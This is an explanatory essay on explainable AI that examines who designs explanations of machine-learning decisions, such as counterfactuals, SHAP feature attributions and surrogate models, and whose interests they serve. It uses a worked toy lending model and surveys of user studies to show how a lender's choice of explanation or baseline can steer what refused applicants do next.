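# Who takes part in designing explanations of machine-learning decisions, and whose interests those explanations serve

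## What is an explanation of a machine-learning decision, and who has a stake in it?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that tries to explain why a machine-learning model produced a particular output, or how the model behaves in general. Lenders, hospitals, employers and courts use such models to make decisions about people, or to support the staff who make them. The procedures researchers have built to explain these outputs are called explanation methods. None of them conveys everything about a model, so someone has to choose what to explain, to whom and in what form. Some researchers in the field argue that too narrow a group makes these choices, and that the resulting explanations suit that group better than they suit the people whose loans or parole are at stake.

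### What a trained model is

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function. Its inputs, or features, are facts about a case, and its output is a number or a category. Numbers called weights determine how much each feature counts. Developers choose the general form of the function, gather past cases with known outcomes, and run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to those outcomes. People therefore "specify how models learn, but not what they learn", as Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI systems.

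A small invented lending model will serve as a running example. A bank scores each applicant like this:

score = 2 × income (in $10,000s) − 3 × late payments + 1 × years at address

The bank approves anyone who scores 10 or more. An applicant who earns $40,000, has one late payment and has lived at her address for two years scores 8 − 3 + 2 = 7, so the bank refuses her. Real credit models are far more complicated, but this one is simple enough that anyone who has the formula can check an explanation against it.

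Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two ways in which a model can be a "black box". The function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. The lending model is a black box only in the second way, since the applicant does not have the formula. But even a small model can be complex. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained what they call a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student, and it had 941 weights. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, point out that a model's computations are often too complex even for the practitioners who deploy it and the regulators who oversee it.

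### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

Some models need no separate explanation, at least for people who have access to them. The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, as Lundberg and Lee observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Rudin's main example is a list of three if-then rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. Rudin reports that the list predicts this as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program widely used in the US justice system that draws on more than 130 factors.

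A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, comes from a separate procedure that somebody runs on the model after training. Rudin's objection to such explanations is partly a matter of logic. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. So a post-hoc explanation of a black box has to be wrong somewhere. The technical word for how closely an explanation matches what the model does is fidelity. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the person reading it cannot tell whether hers is one of them. (It may also be wrong more often for some groups of people than for others, a difference known as a fidelity gap.)

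Two models can produce nearly the same outputs in different ways, and an account of how one works is then a false account of the other. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

Researchers disagree about how far readable models could replace opaque ones. Lundberg and Lee assume that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often complex. Rudin argues that the difference in accuracy between simple and complex models tends to be small when the data consist of meaningful, structured features, though she is more cautious about images. Credit data are mostly structured this way, so her argument is strong for lending. She also identifies a commercial obstacle, which is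 that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if a simple, public model could do the same job. The vendor of a model and the decision subject (the person about whom the model-assisted decision is made) may therefore want different things even before anyone has chosen an explanation method.

### Four kinds of explanation

**Feature attribution** gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. For a linear model, such as the lending model, the share is easy to write down:

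attribution of feature j = weight of j × (the person's value of j − the baseline value of j)

The baseline is the reference case or population that the method compares the person with. Lundberg and Lee's version uses the average value of each feature. The attributions add up to the gap between the person's score and the baseline's, so they explain only why the two scores differ.

The choice of baseline can change how much a feature appears to matter. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, take a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs and explain its output for one man against a baseline of all zeros. Gender gets an attribution of zero if the programmer coded male as 0, as though being male made no difference, but −10 if the programmer coded male as 1. The man and the model's output for him are the same in both cases.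 An average baseline avoids this problem but compares him with someone half male and half female. Chen and colleagues conclude that the criteria for choosing a baseline can be unclear, and that a neutral one may not exist.

Nonlinear models have no single weight per feature to multiply, so Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, uses a solution from game theory. Imagine a firm whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is a weighted average, over every possible group of colleagues, of how much the profit rises when she joins the group. SHAP treats features as the employees and the model's output as the profit. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP has to substitute some value for it, which again requires choosing a baseline.

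**A surrogate model** is a simpler model built to imitate a complicated one, either everywhere or near a single case. LIME, a widely used method, builds one near a single case. It generates variations on the person's case, runs the original model on them, gives the closest variations the most weight, and fits a linear model to the results. The coefficients serve as attributions, so the two categories overlap. Wachter and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off in such local models between how good the approximation is, how easy it is to understand, and the range of cases over which it holds. Outside that range, the approximation may be arbitrarily bad.

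**A counterfactual explanation** states a change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person whose bank refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have granted it on £45,000. Formally, with x for the person's actual features and x′ for the altered ones:

find the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), among all x′ for which the decision flips

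Here d is a measure of distance, which somebody has to choose. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by a measure of how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. This tends to yield explanations in which only a few features change.

Their law-school network shows how the choice of distance measure can change an explanation. They asked what would have to be different for a student to receive exactly the average predicted grade. One student had an earlier grade-point average of 2.7 and an entrance-exam score of 18.3. Under plain squared distance, the nearest counterfactual had an exam score of 20.6 and a grade-point average of 8.4, far beyond any real one. When they scaled each feature by its spread, the nearest counterfactual had a grade-point average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

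*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes the aim of counterfactual explanations as giving people concrete steps towards a different outcome. This makes them well suited to recourse, a person's ability to obtain a better decision by changing things within her control. But the nearest counterfactual may involve something she cannot change, which Wachter and colleagues acknowledge, and they recommend offering several. For people who suspect discrimination, they also note that a counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the model's treatment of that person depends on race. One that leaves race unchanged does not show that the decision was independent of race, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

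**Mechanistic interpretability** tries to establish how a model turns its inputs into an output, whereas feature attribution identifies which inputs matter. Barez and colleagues require such research to engage with the model's internal components and to support causal claims, which in practice means altering a component and observing how the model's behaviour changes. This is the strongest kind of evidence available, but it takes considerable resources, is often incomplete, and requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders seldom have. An applicant refused by a bank could not carry out such an analysis and would probably get little from reading one.

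### Who wants an explanation, and for what

*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop about these questions. The Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies, charities and universities, published it. One of the participants' definitions ties explainability to "a particular stakeholder in a specific context with a chosen goal". A stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses or checks a model, or whom its outputs affect. On this view, it makes little sense to call an explanation good without saying whom it is good for.

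Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort stakeholders into four roles and suggest which types of method suit each.

| Role | Examples | What they want from an explanation | Suggested methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Researchers, engineers | To analyse, debug and improve the model | Feature attribution, surrogates, mechanistic methods |
| Operators | Doctors, bankers | To use the output in making a decision | Counterfactuals |
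| Validators | Auditors, compliance officers | To assess fairness, robustness and compliance with rules | Feature attribution, surrogates, counterfactuals, probing (tests of what information the model's internal states carry) |
| Subjects | Patients, customers | To understand or contest a decision, or to find grounds for trusting it | Counterfactuals |

The bank's data scientists want to know where the score is wrong about people, and the loan officer wants an explanation she can act on and repeat to a customer. An auditor looks for evidence that the bank is treating applicants lawfully. The applicant may want recourse, which means finding out how to qualify next year. She may also want to show that the late payment was the bank's own mistake, or that counting length of residence is unfair. The last two aims are forms of contestation, which means challenging a decision, or the rule behind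 it, as wrong or unfair. An explanation that works well for recourse may be useless for contestation.

One person can hold several of these roles. Dhar and colleagues give the example of a developer who acts as validator during an audit. A loan officer who applies for a mortgage at her own bank is both an operator and a subject.

Dhar and colleagues offer the matching of methods to roles only as a starting point, and their worked example departs from it. For a doctor using a model that predicts hospital readmissions, they choose a bar chart of SHAP values. They then note that building the explanation around the doctor risks leaving out the patient. The scheme also leaves out the deployer, the organisation that uses the model. A bank, for example, has interests that none of its individual employees fully shares. Like the organisations holding people's data that Wachter and colleagues discuss,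 it would rather not disclose trade secrets or help applicants game the score.

A deeper disagreement concerns what subjects know. Dhar and colleagues rate them low on both technical knowledge and knowledge of the domain. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, reject such single scales. They distinguish formal knowledge, learned from textbooks and training, from instrumental knowledge, the skill of applying it, and personal knowledge, gained through lived experience. The applicant may know why the payment was late, or why people in her neighbourhood move so often, and the bank's data scientist probably does not. If Suresh and colleagues are right, leaving subjects out of the design is discourteous to them and also deprives designers of information. They also deny that needs follow from roles, since lawyers, judges and activists may want to contest a decision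 that was not about them.

### Two claims about who builds explanation methods

Suresh and colleagues claim that when a small group builds explanation methods without the people whom the decisions affect, the methods will favour some parties over others, even if nobody intends this. They rely on interest convergence, an idea from critical race theory that people in power tend to support goals that also serve themselves. Their examples are executives who benefit from the status quo and engineers who describe a model in terms that only engineers can follow. Popoola and Sheppard raise a similar concern about demographic groups. They write that much XAI research assumes an explanation method is equally informative for everyone, and they think this assumption has failed.

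Suresh and colleagues' second claim is that researchers and engineers should not be the only people to imagine what the field could cover, because they will tend to study their own problems. The field would then gain many methods for debugging a model but still have few for contesting a decision.

Interest convergence is a general theory of how power works. It gives a reason to expect lopsided explanations, but no measurements of them. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study of organisations, provides some direct evidence about use. It found that engineers and data scientists were the main users of explanations of individual outputs, which they used to audit models before release. That finding fits both claims, but it could also be that the methods were new and their makers tried them first.

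Who takes part in the research does not determine whose interests the explanations serve. Research by a narrow group might still produce a method that serves applicants well, and broader participation would not stop a bank from picking whichever explanation draws the fewest complaints. Intending a method to help a group also does not settle whether it does, as counterfactual explanations illustrate. Wachter and colleagues, who are academics, started from the position of the person facing the decision and wanted explanations that would help her understand it, contest it or change the next one. Suresh and colleagues see the same kind of statement ("Had your income been $3000 higher...") as putting the burden of change on the applicant while leaving the bank's rule unexamined.

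### Receiving an explanation and having a say in it

People use the word "involvement" for several quite different arrangements. Suppose the bank sends every refused applicant a letter giving reasons. The applicants receive an explanation, but the bank has decided everything about it. Now suppose the bank shows two draft letters to a panel of past applicants and asks which is clearer. It is consulting them and may learn a good deal, but it chose the question and can ignore the answer. The panel has no chance to say that both drafts leave out what its members most want to know.

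In a third arrangement, applicants help decide whether the letter gives the passing score, what baseline the bank compares people with, and whether the letter invites a challenge as well as a better application next time. This is participatory design in the strict sense, in which affected people share in the design decisions and are not only studied or asked for their opinions. Suresh and colleagues draw the same distinction between designing for stakeholders and designing with them.

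Writers on the subject do not always distinguish between including stakeholders and understanding their needs. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that "including stakeholders in the development of explanations" and trying harder to understand their needs can prevent preferential treatment. A bank could do the second without giving up any control. Bhatt and colleagues' workshop brought together 15 people in machine-learning development roles, nine policymakers, six legal experts and three designers. All 33 attended in a professional capacity, and the count does not separately list people who had been subject to a model's decision.

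## Who are explanation methods built and tested for, and has this narrowed research?

The workshop those 33 professionals attended in February 2020 grew out of *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, the interview study which found that engineers were the main users of explanations. But people often recommend explanation methods as a way to make models transparent to the public. Partnership on AI's *Explainable AI in Practice* (2020) describes this mismatch as a gap between theory and practice. When the participants discussed how to close the gap, the first theme they raised was the lack of community engagement in developing explanations.

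One of their examples was a tool that tells people why a model rejected their application to rent a flat. Participants expected that brokers, and applicants who already knew how the system worked, would use the explanation to improve their next application, while applicants who were already disadvantaged would stay stuck in a cycle of rejections. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that understanding such differences in real cases would probably require designing and evaluating systems with the communities concerned. The participants' prediction is plausible, but they were professionals who had no data on what tenants do with such explanations.

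### The argument step by step

Suresh and colleagues turned this concern into an argument about power a year later. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers, engineers and the institutions that employ them decide what explanation methods are for.
2. These people often hold power over the people whom the models' decisions affect.
3. People in power tend to support goals that also serve themselves (interest convergence).
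4. So unless people with opposed interests take part, and designers treat their input as crucial, the resulting methods will fit the needs of those in power.

The interest-convergence argument predicts a shortage of tools only where interests conflict, as they do over tools for showing that the bank's rule is unfair. The argument also allows for shared benefits. If the bank's engineer uses a feature attribution to discover that the model misjudges people who move often, applicants gain as well. The bank may also be glad to tell applicants how to qualify, since it makes money by lending. A large supply of debugging tools would not confirm the argument, because several more ordinary theories predict the same thing.

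Suresh and colleagues also give a reason that does not depend on anyone's motives. They quote the action researchers Greenwood and Levin, who observe that local people quickly feel the consequences of an error, whereas researchers rarely find out whether they were right. According to feminist standpoint theory, people in different positions may also disagree about what counts as an error. Designers can remedy their own lack of knowledge by asking people, but asking does not remove a conflict of interest.

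### Who receives explanations inside organisations

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* is based on interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose organisations did not yet use explanation methods, and the rest described current practice.

In five of the eight selected uses the study lists, the explanations went to machine-learning engineers. In the other three, they went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None of the listed recipients were the people the decisions were about. One organisation was working on counterfactual explanations to help people correct errors in their applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme, but the study lists engineers as the audience. Another organisation advised lenders whose customer-support staff could use Shapley values to tell applicants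 what had gone into a decision, but the applicants did not see the values themselves.

The interviewees mostly gave technical reasons for this. Explanations often clashed with the judgement of domain experts, some took too long to compute, and some could have leaked private training data. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the method kept picking out the same unusual drivers for everybody, so drivers learned nothing about their own cases.

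These interviews are good evidence that engineers were the main audience in the organisations studied, around 2019, but weaker evidence about organisations in general. Most of those describing current practice belonged to the Partnership on AI, and about half of the interviewees there were research scientists or engineers, who would know most about their own uses. The interviewers also heard only the organisations' side. A bank might sincerely believe that its explanations are too unreliable to show to applicants, but that belief might also serve the bank's interests.

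### What research papers set out to do

Suresh and colleagues looked for a similar imbalance in published research by recording which objectives each of 58 papers discussed. A paper could count towards more than one objective. The examples in the table apply their categories to the lending model.

| Objective | Papers (of 58) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Debug or improve a model | 21 | The data scientist finds out where the score is wrong |
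| Justify a decision or action | 21 | The loan officer tells a customer why the bank refused her |
| Comply with standards or rules | 17 | The bank satisfies an auditor |
| Decide how to act on an output | 13 | The applicant works out how to qualify next year |
| Learn about a domain | 10 | An analyst learns what predicts missed payments |
| Contest a decision | 7 | The applicant shows that the late payment was the bank's mistake |
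| Understand how one's data is used | 6 | The applicant learns that length of residence counts |

The papers on contestation and data use mostly gave legal arguments for meeting those needs and did little to develop ways to meet them.

Suresh and colleagues chose the papers by hand, through keyword searches, citations and earlier surveys, so the proportions are not estimates for the whole field. They also left out papers that introduced a new technique without discussing its intended users. Those papers probably serve other developers more often than they serve applicants, so the real imbalance is probably larger than the table shows. But Suresh and colleagues deny that debugging concerns only developers, so the 21 papers in the top row are not all for engineers.

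Comparing justifying with contesting seems more informative than comparing debugging with contesting, because a loan officer who justifies a refusal and an applicant who contests it have conflicting interests in the same decision. Three times as many papers discussed justifying decisions as contesting them. Interest convergence predicts this pattern, but the sample is small, and some papers on justification discussed what organisations owe to decision subjects.

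### How often researchers test explanations on people

A method meant for applicants could still fail them, so it matters whether researchers test it with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in Scopus, a database of academic literature. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", which left 253 papers. They read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, included some kind of human study.

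This figure is a minimum, because Suh and colleagues read only the papers that passed the second search, and the list of search terms does not include the word "study". A paper whose abstract mentions a "user study" but none of the listed phrases would therefore count as having no human test. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) found 206 user studies published by July 2022, even after excluding those with five or fewer participants. That total includes studies of existing explanations as well as tests of new methods, so the two counts are not strictly comparable, but 128 is clearly too low. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share only to 7%. That is fair, but their search still does not support a claim as strong as the one in their paper's title.

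Better estimates come from reviews of every paper in a smaller set. A review by Nauta and colleagues, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences tested explanations with users. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 11% included user studies, while 56% tested fidelity. These percentages are approximate, because the language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers. They also leave out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

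Between a tenth and a fifth therefore seems a reasonable estimate for machine-learning conferences, which is low for methods whose stated purpose is to make models understandable. The tests are also often weak. Suh and colleagues found that many of the 128 papers tested little more than whether participants thought the output was explainable, and 13 did not report how many people took part.

### Who takes part in the tests

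Researchers test explanations on non-specialists as well as specialists. Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, reviewed 79 evaluations with users, excluding those that involved only developers. They found that 33 involved general or non-expert users, 29 involved domain experts, and 17 mixed technical and non-technical people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also reports that the vast majority of studies recruit non-experts.

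But most non-experts in these studies stand in for decision subjects. The 128 participants in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and 95% of them used AI at least weekly. They judged explanations in seven invented scenarios, one of them about credit risk. Someone who reads about an imaginary loan refusal has no late payment to dispute and no reason to wonder whether the bank's records are right. She can say whether a chart is clear, but she is much less likely to notice that it leaves out what a refused applicant would need to challenge the decision.

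In medicine, researchers more often recruit the people who will use the tool, but those people are usually clinicians. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, classified the participants in 82 studies using Suresh and colleagues' three types of knowledge. Seventy-five studies mainly involved people with formal medical knowledge. Only eight drew on personal experience, chiefly that of patients, and only three of those examined how people who had lived with a particular condition responded to explanations. Clinicians were sensible people to ask because most of the systems supported professionals' decisions, though Suresh and colleagues could reply that this reflects an earlier decision to build explanations for doctors rather than patients.

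The pool of participants is also geographically narrow. Peters and Carman sorted their 206 studies by whether the participants came from countries that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Of the 107 studies that named a country or region, 87 (81.3%) had only WEIRD participants. The other 99 gave no location. The share across all 206 would be 42% if none of those 99 had only WEIRD participants, and 90% if all of them did. It is probably nearer the top of that range, because many studies recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a paid-task website most of whose workers live in the United States. Their search for studies is also more than four years old.

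Peters and Carman think this matters because psychologists have found that people in individualist cultures tend to explain behaviour by what someone believes or wants, while people in collectivist cultures refer more to roles, norms and circumstances. Nearly 89% of the studies tested explanations in terms of a model's internal factors. Peters and Carman note that none compared how people from different cultures respond to the two kinds of explanation. The psychological findings also concern explanations of human behaviour, and may not apply to explanations of a credit score. Their review therefore shows that researchers have studied a narrow population and often generalised beyond it, but establishing whether other populations are worse served would require direct tests of comprehension outside Western countries.

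These counts show that affected people have had a small part in the research, and that contestation has received little attention in the papers Suresh and colleagues chose. They don't show that research has narrowed over time. To show that, someone would have to apply the same categories to papers from different years.

### How a narrow start could last

Even if engineers built the early methods for themselves simply because they were the ones with models to debug, later researchers might keep working on the same problems for reasons that have little to do with engineers' needs.

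Software is one reason research concentrates on a few explanation methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved explanations. About 53% had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47% because it was popular. Only 29% cited rigorous research behind it. Feature attribution was the most common type, at 71%. Peixoto and colleagues found a similar concentration in tests with users, where SHAP appeared in 33 of 79 papers, LIME in 30, and counterfactual explanations in nine. A student who wants to run a study next month will probably use a popular package.

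This explanation is incomplete, because researchers have partly moved to other methods despite SHAP's convenient software. Feature attribution, which includes SHAP, accounted for 18% of the 617 conference papers. The largest category, at 31%, was concept-based explanation, which looks for ideas a human would recognise in a model's internal states, followed by mechanistic interpretability at 19%. But the newer methods are hardly closer to what an applicant could use.

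Automatic metrics may have a more lasting effect. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, examined eleven surveys of evaluation and found a heavy reliance on tests that involve no people. In one popular deletion metric, researchers mask the features that an explanation ranks highest, one after another, and measure how quickly the model's confidence falls. They treat a steep fall as a sign of fidelity, although masking can also produce unnatural inputs that would confuse the model regardless of the explanation.

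In the lending example, an explanation that ranks the late payment first might do very well on such a metric, because removing the late payment changes the applicant's score a great deal. It would do equally well if the late payment were the bank's clerical error. An applicant who wants to contest the decision mainly needs to know whether that record is accurate, which masking cannot show. If journals and conferences reward improvements on this kind of metric, researchers have a reason to work on fidelity even if they care about applicants. Benchmarks can have a similar effect. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* took all its scenarios from published studies and established benchmarks, which helps with comparison but also carries over earlier researchers' choice of tasks.

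Funding could have the same effect, and the obvious case to examine is the explainable AI programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) calls the programme's directions and guidelines an important focal point for the field. The programme did consider users. Its goal was to help end users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reports that the funded teams assessed whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and performance. National Academies slides give a total of 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies.

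DARPA's explainable AI program mainly thought of the "user" as someone who works with a system. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists questions this person would want answered, including "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" In an interview for TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), Gunning spoke of autonomous vehicles in the air and under water. These are reasonable concerns for a military funder, but they leave out the question a refused applicant might ask about whether the system should be using a particular fact about her at all. DARPA may have encouraged the whole field to think of the operator as the typical user, but its influence on researchers' choice of topic remains a guess because nobody in this literature has compared the groups it funded with similar groups it did not.

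The evidence that regulation narrowed the research is weaker still. In interviews for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, data scientists at financial firms wanted explanations partly to pass internal audits under SR 11-7, US guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. But US regulators issued SR 11-7 in 2011, before LIME and SHAP existed, so they cannot have written it around those tools. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead favors explanations for the people affected, since it entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, only 9% of practitioners named compliance as a goal of their explanations. There is little sign that past rules entrenched today's methods, though future rules may.

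### Rival explanations, and how to tell them apart

Several other accounts would explain the imbalance without appealing to power. One is that debugging is easier to formalise, though this seems to explain only part of the imbalance. An engineer can see whether the error rate has fallen, whereas success in contesting a decision depends on the law, the records and the official who hears the appeal. But counterfactual explanations show that researchers can formalise at least one of the applicant's aims, recourse. Researchers in this field also don't seem to need formal clarity to do their work, since Moshkovitz and colleagues found that only 11% of papers formally defined any objective of explanation.

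A simpler explanation is that developers have access to the model, while a researcher who wants to help applicants contest a bank's decisions usually cannot get it. Cost is another explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, on anecdotal evidence, that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slower and more expensive. Refused applicants are harder to find than members of an online panel, and harder still to recruit if the bank will not help. But cost does not explain everything, because in the evaluations that Peixoto and colleagues reviewed, researchers already had plenty of lay participants and still mostly tested SHAP and LIME.

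Moshkovitz and colleagues argue instead that the field developed methods before deciding what they were for. Some 77% of the papers they analysed proposed a new method. On their account, the problem comes from what gets researchers published, and it harms almost everybody. They say that organisations often generate explanations and then discard them, and 44% of the practitioners they surveyed did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Suresh and colleagues expect the methods to fit the needs of the people who build them, which these findings call into question. Still, about three-quarters of the practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues said that explanations had helped them at least moderately. Even if the methods serve builders badly, they may serve applicants worse.

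Different evidence would bear on each of these accounts:

- **Access.** Researchers could look at decisions for which the model is public. If access is the main obstacle, tools for contestation should be much more common there.
- **Cost.** A funder could pay for the recruitment of affected people in two sets of projects, and let them choose the research question in only one set. If both sets produced the same mixture of tools, cost would be the better explanation. If contestation appeared mainly where affected people chose the question, that would support Suresh and colleagues.
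- **Interests.** Investigators could look for explanations that a deployer already has and trusts but does not release. A bank that tells applicants how to qualify next year, and withholds equally reliable information that would help them appeal, is behaving as interest convergence predicts. A bank that withholds both may simply distrust its methods.
- **Change over time.** Someone could repeat Suresh and colleagues' coding on random samples of papers from several years, which would also settle whether the field has become narrower.

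On present evidence, access and cost probably explain much of the attention to debugging, since both are plainly real and neither requires a conflict of interest. The argument from power explains better than they do why justification gets more attention than contestation.

### Access to explanations of large language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make access more pressing. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) describe asking ChatGPT to summarise one of their own papers. The summary gave made-up author names and added a third dimension to a framework that had two. Although they were specialists in explainable AI, they had no way to find out why. Such services run on the provider's servers, behind interfaces that do not let outsiders inspect the model's weights or activations (the values its internal units take for a given input).

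Tools that inspect a model's internals require access to its weights, so they are mainly useful to the company that trained it and to researchers who have that access. Some developers publish their models' weights, but most people lack the expertise and hardware to study them. Ehsan and Riedl doubt that access alone would help an ordinary user. They ask what a schoolboy who wants to use ChatGPT for his homework would gain from knowing what makes neuron 2142 activate.

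Along with the answer, an ordinary user may see documents the system retrieved from the web, which she can check. She may also see a chain of thought, in which the model sets out steps towards its answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues count chain-of-thought explanations among post-hoc methods, so the fidelity of these explanations needs testing too. Ehsan and Riedl favour aids that work from outside the model, such as breaking a question into smaller ones whose answers the user can verify. By 2026 researchers were also using language models to explain other explanations. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* tested whether text from a language model changed people's sense of understanding and trust when they looked at charts from methods such as SHAP and LIME. Felt understanding and trust reflect how an explanation seems to a reader, so a fluent but mistaken commentary could do well on both.

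When an organisation uses someone else's language model to help make decisions, it also loses access to the model's internals. A bank that trained its own credit model could examine the weights. If it sends applicants' files to a chatbot company's model instead, its data scientists can only vary the inputs and watch the outputs, and its auditors depend on what the company discloses. The applicant has even less access, since she sees neither the instructions the bank gave the model nor the model's reply unless the bank chooses to show her or a law obliges it to.

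## How can the choice of explanation favour one party over another?

Even with the invented lending model, which has only three inputs, a bank could explain its decisions truthfully and still steer what applicants do next in a way that puts them at a disadvantage.

### Three true answers

The refused applicant ($40,000, one late payment, two years at her address) scores 7 and needs 10. Any one of three changes would have brought approval:

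| Change | New score | What she could do with this information |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 more income | 11 − 3 + 2 = 10 | Look for better-paid work |
| No late payment | 8 − 0 + 2 = 10 | Check whether the record is right, since she cannot undo the payment |
| Three more years at the address | 8 − 3 + 5 = 10 | Wait, or ask why the bank counts this |

Combinations work too, such as $10,000 more income and one more year. All of these statements match the model, so the bank could truthfully report any of them. But if the late payment is the bank's clerical error, only the middle row would prompt her to find out. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual explanation would expose the mistake only if it happened to mention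 that ratio. They suggest a simpler safeguard, showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct.

Reporting the "nearest" change still involves a choice, because someone has to decide how much income is equivalent to a year of residence. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan imagine two lenders with different data, which lead one to equate a year on the job with $5,000 of income and the other with $10,000. At $5,000 a year, earning $15,000 more and waiting three years are equally near for our applicant. At $10,000, the extra income is nearer. If a year were worth only $2,500, waiting would be nearer. None of these rates reflects how hard either change would be for her.

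A method designed for recourse would probably leave out the late payment, because she cannot change the past. That is sensible if she only wants advice, but the late payment is what she most needs to check. Barocas and colleagues argue more generally that searching for easy changes can conceal how far a decision depended on something fixed, such as race.

Even good advice can fail if it leaves out what the applicant must not change. If she finds a $55,000 job in another town and moves there, her years at her address fall to zero. Her score is then 11 − 3 + 0 = 8, and the bank refuses her again. If she stays where she is for two years and gets a $5,000 rise, she scores 9 − 3 + 4 = 10 and gets the loan.

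The bank also chooses which better outcome to explain. It might offer an expensive loan to people who score 10 and a cheap one to people who score 14. An applicant who qualifies for neither might need $15,000 more income for the expensive loan and $35,000 more for the cheap one. Barocas and colleagues argue that a lender could advise the applicant on how to get the interest rate it thinks suits her, or the one that earns it the most money. She might not realise that the advice concerned a particular rate, or that a cheaper loan existed.

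### The comparison group

The bank has a similar choice with feature attributions, because it has to pick a baseline. The table shows the applicant's attributions against three baseline groups.

| Comparison group | Group's score | Income | Late payments | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants ($60,000, one late payment, six years) | 15 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Her neighbours ($40,000, no late payments, four years) | 12 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
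| Applicants who only just passed ($45,000, no late payments, one year) | 10 | −1 | −3 | +1 |

Compared with all applicants, she lost points for income and length of residence, and the late payment made no difference. Compared with her neighbours, the late payment was the main reason and income was irrelevant. Compared with people who only just passed, her two years at the address counted in her favour. The model and her score are the same in all three comparisons. A bank that wanted to avoid questions about its payment records would prefer to compare her with all applicants, and one that wanted to avoid questions about length of residence would prefer to compare her with people who only just passed.

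US credit rules allow this choice. They require lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and the official guidance suggests two ways to find them. A lender can compare the applicant with all applicants, or with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Our applicant's late payment would top the list under one method and be left out under the other. Barocas and colleagues say it is unclear whether lenders use either method.

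The guidance also lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short or too long. In practice, lenders give no more than four reasons, so when a lending model has dozens of inputs, they leave most of them out.

These comparisons answer different questions, and each is reasonable. She might want to know why she scored lower than a typical applicant, or why she scored lower than her neighbours. The problem arises when the bank gives a "main reason" in its letter without identifying the comparison group.

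### Advice to one applicant, or evidence about the rule

All of these explanations are about one person, so none of them shows how the rule treats different groups. Suppose renters have lived at their addresses for two years on average and homeowners for eight. Each year adds a point, so the average owner gets six more points than the average renter, who would need $30,000 more income to make up the difference. With the average owner's eight years, our applicant would have scored 8 − 3 + 8 = 13 and passed.

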